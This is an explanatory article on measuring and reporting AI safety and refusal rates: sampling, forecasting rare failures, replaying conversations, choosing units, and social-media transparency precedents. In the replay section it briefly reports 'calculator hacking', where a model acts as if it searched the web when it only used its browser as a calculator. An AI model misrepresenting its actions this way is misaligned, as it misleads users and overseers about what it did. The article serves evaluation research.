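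Giving both models the same prompts can provide much stronger evidence. Miller recommends comparing the results prompt by prompt, because prompts that are difficult for one model tend to be difficult for the other. Suppose the old model also failed all ten prompts that the new one failed. The new model then fixed ten failures and introduced none, which would happen by chance only 0.2% of the time. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, the new model fixed 20 and introduced ten, and the chance is about 10% again. If developers published the overlap, readers could tell these cases apart.

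### Asking the same prompt again

Evaluators often sample several responses to each prompt, because a model's answers vary. This makes the estimate for those prompts more precise but adds no new prompts. Miller separates the two sources of variation. With n prompts and K responses to each:

variance of the score = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt ÷ K) ÷ n

If prompts' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, collecting two responses per prompt instead of one cuts the variance of the average rate by a third. Collecting six instead of one cuts it by five-ninths, and even an unlimited number would cut it by only two-thirds. Doubling the number of prompts would cut it by half, and adding more prompts would keep reducing it toward zero.

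Repeated responses to one prompt form a cluster, so the design effect applies here too. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated runs on coding tasks. At those values, 100 tasks run ten times each give about as much information as 105 to 158 independent observations, instead of 1,000. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found the same problem with repeated judgements, where ten ratings of an item by one language model gave as much information as between one and two independent ratings.

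The number of responses also affects what a published rate means. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a system card in which 4 of 328 prompts failed (95% interval 0.33%–3.09%). The card doesn't give the number of failed responses, but it reports that the model failed in about half of its responses to one of the four prompts. If every prompt had the same number of responses, and one failed response was enough to fail a prompt, between about 0.15% and 1.07% of responses failed.

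Setting the temperature to zero makes answers more repeatable, but Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time could appear never to do so if the model always gives its most likely answer.

### When rare failures become certain

ChatGPT received 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. At that volume, a failure that occurred once in a billion messages would have happened about 18 times a week, but a test with 10,000 prompts would almost certainly have missed it. When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives only an upper bound on the failure rate.

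Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use repeated sampling to get more information from a test without failures. For each prompt, they estimate the "elicitation probability", which is the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a 1% chance will usually appear safe if the evaluator samples it once. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, then estimate how high the highest probability would be in a much larger set:

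1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the size of the deployment.

In a simplified example with two points, the top 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.1%. The line through these points gives 0.56% for the top 1 in 10,000 and 2.1% for the top 1 in 100,000.

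To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate its probability without generating responses.

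The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of more than 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

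Errors were much smaller, at 0.17 orders of magnitude, when the researchers sampled real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. That experiment excluded substances for which a prompt had already succeeded in at least half of 100 samples. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

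The longest forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered three orders of magnitude, while extrapolating from 1,000 test prompts to 18 billion messages covers more than seven. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when they fail. Even an accurate extrapolation might therefore not apply to the prompts attackers end up using.

### Replaying real conversations

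OpenAI deals with part of that problem by having a new model write the final reply to past conversations, since the messages come from real users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked this method's forecasts against what happened after release, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They also compared the forecasts with results on "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously made models misbehave.

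These are some of the changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4:

| | Real use, per 100,000 replies | Replayed conversations, per 100,000 replies | Challenging prompts, share failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1% → 5.7% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |
| Sexual content | 88.7 → 110.2 | 100.3 → 92.1 | 3.9% → 6.7% |

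Across three releases, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases that had forecasts from both the replay and the challenging prompts, and in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. On extremism, the challenging prompts gave two perfect scores while the real rate rose more than fivefold. On sexual content, only the challenging prompts predicted the direction correctly.

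Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecast of no change would also produce a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

The replay's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that without those differences, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

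The GPT-5.4 forecasts were only partly prospective. The team registered a first set before release, then improved the software and registered a new set after release but before looking at the results. After seeing the results, it also corrected two mistakes in the comparison data.

Rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although product updates may explain some of that. A change between the week before a release and the week after could therefore be ordinary variation, even with a very large sample.

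Outside researchers can try the same approach with public conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

Even large samples can miss rare failures. The team designed its audit of about 700,000 live replies to find any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of them. If ChatGPT sent 18 billion replies a week, misbehaviour just below that threshold could occur about 500,000 times a week. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, but this won't reveal failures that depend on new abilities the old conversations didn't require.

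## Which unit to report, and what a full statement contains

A developer with complete logs can calculate the same rate per prompt, conversation, user or organisation. Which one it should publish depends on what readers want to find out.

| Question | Unit that fits it |
| --- | --- |
| Is the new version worse than the old one? | Identical test prompts, run on both versions |
| How often do safeguards interrupt legitimate work? | Active users, with the number of interruptions each one had |
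| How many people in distress use the service? | People, over a stated period |
| How many groups are misusing the model? | Organisations or linked accounts |

### Prompts

Prompts suit engineers who want to know whether a change has broken something. The argument goes as follows:

1. A fair comparison gives both versions the same input.
2. Evaluators can repeat a single prompt exactly. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first reply, so two versions soon receive different inputs.
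3. Single prompts are cheap to test and grade. Generating 20,000 responses covers 20,000 different prompts, but only 1,000 conversations of 20 turns.
4. For a given budget, prompts are therefore the best way to find changes between versions.

The main objection to single-prompt tests is that some harm builds up over several replies. Claude Mythos 5, for example, scored near-perfectly on single prompts about suicide and self-harm, but not on whole conversations. A single-prompt test can catch a new fault without measuring every harm, but only if the fault shows up in single responses. It will miss the fault if a new version gives in more easily when a user keeps pushing.

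### Conversations

If someone makes the same harmful request ten times in one conversation, and the model refuses nine times and then helps, the refusal rate per prompt is 90%, yet the person got what they wanted. If the model refuses a harmless question but answers it once the person rewords it, the rate is 50%, but the person suffered only a short delay. In both cases, a reader has to look at the whole conversation to see the outcome.

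A refusal can also end the conversation. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"), estimated how often this happens. When people send nearly identical prompts, a model may refuse some and answer others by chance. Kireyev used this variation to compare how often users sent a second message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the prompt's content and riskiness.

The data came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of chatbot conversations. Kireyev analysed each model separately in each pool of conversations, and 13 of these model-pool pairs had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven pairs, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

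The adjustment changes the result a lot for some models. With Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjusted difference was 3 points and could have been due to chance. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whether or not the model refuses.

The effect also depends on who is using the model. A refusal from GPT-4o led to an estimated drop of 7.6 points in WildChat's general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample with additional risky conversations. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate was a rise of 8.2 points, but the interval ran from −5.9 to +22.2. In that group, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal retried or escalated the refused request. More messages after a refusal can therefore mean that the user is still trying to get around it.

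That interval is so wide because a few people account for much of the data. The GPT-3.5 Turbo sample had 29,936 conversations from 10,130 users, about three each. Allowing for repeat users made the standard error 6.55 times larger. If nobody had more than three conversations, the standard error could have grown by a factor of at most 1.7 (√3). For it to grow by a factor of 6.55, at least one user must have had about 43 conversations (6.55²).

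Kireyev measures whether people abandon a conversation, not whether they stop using the product. Someone who abandons a conversation counts the same whether they start another a minute later or cancel their account the next day. The largest estimate, 17.4 percentage points, is therefore an increase in abandoned conversations and not the share of customers lost. If a service refused 1% of opening prompts and each refusal had this effect, about 0.17% of all conversations would end early because of refusals.

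The main objection to conversation rates is that they depend on length, since longer conversations have more chances to go wrong. A developer can respond by publishing separate rates for short, medium and long conversations. But if refusals end conversations, as Kireyev found for about half of the combinations, many conversations with refusals will be short because of the refusal, which makes the short group's refusal rate misleadingly high. A better option is to report the refusal rate for first prompts, then for second prompts among conversations that got that far, and so on.

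### Users

A helpline that expects referrals from a chatbot needs to know how many people might call. Fifty distressed messages could come from one person or from fifty, and the helpline would need different staffing in each case. Fifty mistaken blocks are also a bigger burden if one person gets them all. A user rate distinguishes these cases if the developer also publishes the number of events per affected user.

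Counting users is difficult because developers see accounts instead of people. Social media companies have the same problem, even with a legal definition. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report their average monthly users in each member state, and anyone who uses both the app and the website should count once. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google said that privacy limits on tracking people across devices might lead to overcounting, although its figures covered signed-in users.

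If a chatbot developer overcounted its users by the same factor of 2.6 but counted each affected person only once, a true rate of 1% of users would appear as 0.38%.

A count of accounts can still be useful if it is labelled as one, and an error that stays the same from month to month has little effect on a trend. The count is less useful for absolute numbers, such as how many people might need a helpline. It also doesn't help a developer whose business customers pass on requests without identifying their users.

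### Organisations

Counting organisations is useful when reporting misuse because one attacker can open many accounts. If a single group controls 50 flagged accounts, investigators have one case. A business customer also has a contract with the developer, and the developer can ask the customer to explain the flagged requests or cut off its access.

Organisation rates can also show whether misuse is concentrated. For example, Anthropic originally estimated that the traffic affected by its safeguard on frontier model development was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

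One objection is that such figures may reveal who the customers are. If a developer serves three drug companies and reports that one of them accounts for 40% of its biology flags, people in the industry may be able to guess which one. The developer can avoid this by reporting on a broader group. For example, "the most-flagged 1% of organisations account for 80% of flags" shows the concentration without identifying a sector.

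Attackers try to hide the links between their accounts, and the better they do so, the more separate organisations the developer counts. An organisation count is therefore less reliable for attackers, the people it is supposed to find, than for ordinary customers. Developers could partly make up for this by also reporting how many harmful tasks the model completed, since that number doesn't depend on who controls which account.

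### How social media companies came to count views

Social media companies have had a similar debate about whether to count posts, removals or views. Facebook (2018) argued for views, on the grounds that hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech seen ten times in 30 minutes. Counting posts would treat the two as equal, and measuring the time before removal would rank the second as worse.

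Meta, formerly Facebook, defines prevalence as the estimated share of all content views that were of content that breaks its rules. It acknowledges that this measure assumes harm is proportional to the number of views. *Meta's Widely Viewed Content Report* gives the example of someone who sees the same post every morning for a week, which adds seven views but only one viewer.

Facebook had previously emphasized its proactive rate, the share of removed content that it found before users reported it, which was over 97% for hate speech. But as Facebook (2021) pointed out, the rate doesn't show what the company missed. If a platform removes 1,000 posts and finds 970 of them itself, its proactive rate is 97% whether it missed another 100 posts or another 100,000. A claim that an AI safeguard stopped 99% of *known* misuse has the same weakness. Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022)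 calls prevalence the best answer to "How safe is the platform?"

YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the estimated share of a quarter's views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. MediaPost's *New YouTube Metric Shows Percentage Of Views From Content That Violates Policies* gives the rate as 0.16% to 0.18% when YouTube launched the metric in 2021.

Both companies have people review a sample of views, so they don't depend on an automatic detector to find violations. If YouTube's range was a 95% interval from a simple random sample, reviewers had to check about 650,000 views. Estimating a rate of 0.01% to within a tenth of its value, as a chatbot developer might want to for signs of psychosis, would take about 3.8 million messages. Meta reduces the work for some categories by sampling more heavily where violations are more likely. When it still finds too few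 violations for a precise estimate, it publishes an upper limit.

Views are less useful for chatbots than for social media. A million people may see one post, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's reply, so counting views gives roughly the same result as counting responses. Meta's figures also exclude private messages, the part of its services most like a chatbot conversation.

Meta's approach to fake accounts is a better precedent. For these, it reports the share of monthly active accounts that are fake, because it assumes the harm depends on how many exist, even if nobody sees them. An AI developer could likewise choose a different unit for each kind of harm.

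### Reporting rules that set the unit

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires online platforms to use its reporting templates and explains what to count, with examples. If a platform receives two orders to remove content, one listing ten items and the other listing one, it must report two orders and eleven items. If it receives two notices about the same video, it must count both.

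The templates also cover the accuracy, precision and recall of each type of automated moderation system, and how often users saw prohibited content, for example as a share of views. Platforms must explain any substantive change in how they define or calculate their figures. AI developers have no such template for their safeguards.

Trujillo and colleagues found that the first reports under these templates were still hard to compare. Snapchat listed 1,755,538 actions that followed notices from users in the EU's public database, but 2,961 in its own report. The accuracy figures have a less obvious problem. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, so it depends on how much of the test material broke the rules. If a platform calculated all three measures on the same items, a reader can work out that share:

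share that broke the rules = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Calculated share that broke the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145% |

YouTube's figures imply that its system missed almost all the items that broke the rules. Only about 1% of the items did, so a system that never removed anything would also have scored 98.9%. TikTok's accuracy is lower, but 96% of its items broke the rules, perhaps because it measured accuracy on content its system had already flagged. The two accuracy figures therefore don't show which system is better.

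Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items, because with a precision of 94% and a recall of 95%, accuracy can't be lower than about 90%. Snapchat may have averaged results from different countries or systems.

A shared template makes rates comparable only if it also specifies which items a platform should use to measure its detector.

### What AI guidance asks for

The US standards agency NIST has drafted guidance on testing language models, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The practices are voluntary, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026) says the draft asks evaluators to set clear objectives, document how they intend to use the measurements and qualify their claims. Evaluators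 could hardly do these things well without stating the unit. But the draft is about benchmarks, so it doesn't settle how to report live use.

A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, deals with statistics and warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can mix up different notions of performance, such as accuracy on the benchmark's own questions and accuracy on all questions of that kind. A model that fails 2 of 1,000 safety prompts has a failure rate of exactly 0.2% on those responses, but its failure rate on similar prompts could be several times higher. Anyone publishing an interval should therefore say which of the two it covers.

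The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government bodies that evaluate AI, with ten members including the EU, the UK and the US. Its *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to define precisely what they measure and to check automatic grading against human judgements on a representative sample. Both practices would improve reports of safety rates. However, the document does not cover refusal testing, the interpretation of results, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

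The same document says that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (results carry over from the test to real conditions) and reproducibility. Nobody can reproduce a refusal rate without knowing what the evaluator counted, so the code arguably implies that evaluators must state the unit. This reasoning is harder to apply to "less than 5% of sessions", which describes real use rather than an evaluation.

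AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, fixes the unit in advance by grading systems on the share of their responses that violate its standard. But if a company quotes only the grade, readers have to look up what the benchmark counted.

None of these requirements clearly obliges a developer to define "session" when it publishes a usage figure in a launch announcement.

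### Reasons to publish less

Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, accepts that no public document can include everything a developer knows, but argues that readers should be able to follow the steps from a test to its result and from the result to a safety claim. The unit and the dates take only a few words to state, so brevity is a weak reason for leaving them out. Developers have better reasons for withholding some other details.

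To count people in crisis, a developer has to link signs of suicidal thinking to accounts, which creates a sensitive record. The developer could replace the account names with temporary codes and delete the codes after a week. This would still allow a weekly user rate, and the developer could explain to readers why there is no monthly or yearly one.

Some details could help attackers, but a detector's overall recall probably helps them very little. Facebook reported a recall of 52% for its automated moderation, which shows that the system missed about half of prohibited content but not which content it missed. Recall for each jailbreak technique would help an attacker much more, because it would show which technique to try. A developer could publish the overall figure and give the breakdown only to trusted reviewers.

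Commercial secrecy is a reasonable argument for withholding total usage, but not for withholding rates. Competitors can't work out the number of users from a user rate of 0.15% unless the developer also publishes the number of people affected. If that number is 1.2 million, the total is 800 million users. A company may also be discouraged from publishing by the worry that it will look worse than a rival that publishes nothing. A common template would reduce this disincentive.

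The last reason is that definitions and detectors keep changing. Social media companies publish figures anyway and explain the changes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook to better training for labelling, not to an increase in such content. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* warns that YouTube's rate will rise if its rules expand to cover new types of content.

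Outside review can cover some of what a developer keeps private. Google hired a statistician, Barnett, to review YouTube's method. Barnett studied internal documents, interviewed the company's data scientists, and called the method "thoroughly sensible" in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021). Readers have to trust a reviewer paid by Google, but they have more to go on than the company's word. An outside reviewer could similarly check an AI developer's session definition and its detector's errors without publishing any conversations.

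### A checklist and a worked example

A full statement of a safety or refusal rate gives:

- Event: what happened, and whether the user, the model or a filter did it.
- Unit: what the rate is a share of, with a definition if the unit is a session.
- Population: which products, customers or test prompts the figure covers, and which it leaves out.
- Window: the first and last dates.
- Detector: who or what decided that the event had happened, and how often it was wrong in each direction.
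- Sample size and interval: how many independent units there were, and what the interval covers.
- Concentration: how many events each affected user or organisation had.
- Version: which model and safeguards were running, and what has changed since the last published figure.

Here is a full statement of the claim "Our safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions" for an imaginary chatbot. Every number, date and version in it is invented.

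> From 1 to 28 September, our safeguards sent at least one request to a weaker model in 4.2% of sessions in our web and mobile apps (420,000 of 10 million). The figure excludes the API. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. This affected 0.6% of prompts and 9% of the 1 million active accounts. The most affected 1% of all active accounts had 40% of the affected sessions. Reviewers read 2,000 randomly chosen affected sessions and found no request that our policy prohibits in 65% of them (95% interval 63% to 67%). That 65% includes sessions with harmless requests that we block on purpose as a safety margin. Reviewers also read 20,000 randomly chosen sessions in which no safeguard had triggered, and found a prohibited request in four (0.02%, 95% interval 0.008% to 0.051%). We counted every app session, so the 4.2% has no sampling error for this period. The weekly rate varied from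 3.9% to 4.6%. Model 3.0 and safeguard version 2.1 ran throughout. Our August figure, using the same definitions, was 4.4%.

A reader can calculate from this that affected accounts averaged 4.7 affected sessions each. The reviewers' findings also imply that the safeguards caught about 99% of sessions with a prohibited request, although the reviewers may also have missed some of the requests that the safeguards missed.

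If the developer has room for only one sentence in its launch announcement, it could write, "In September, we sent at least one request to a weaker model in 4.2% of app sessions, and about two-thirds of those sessions contained nothing our policy prohibits."
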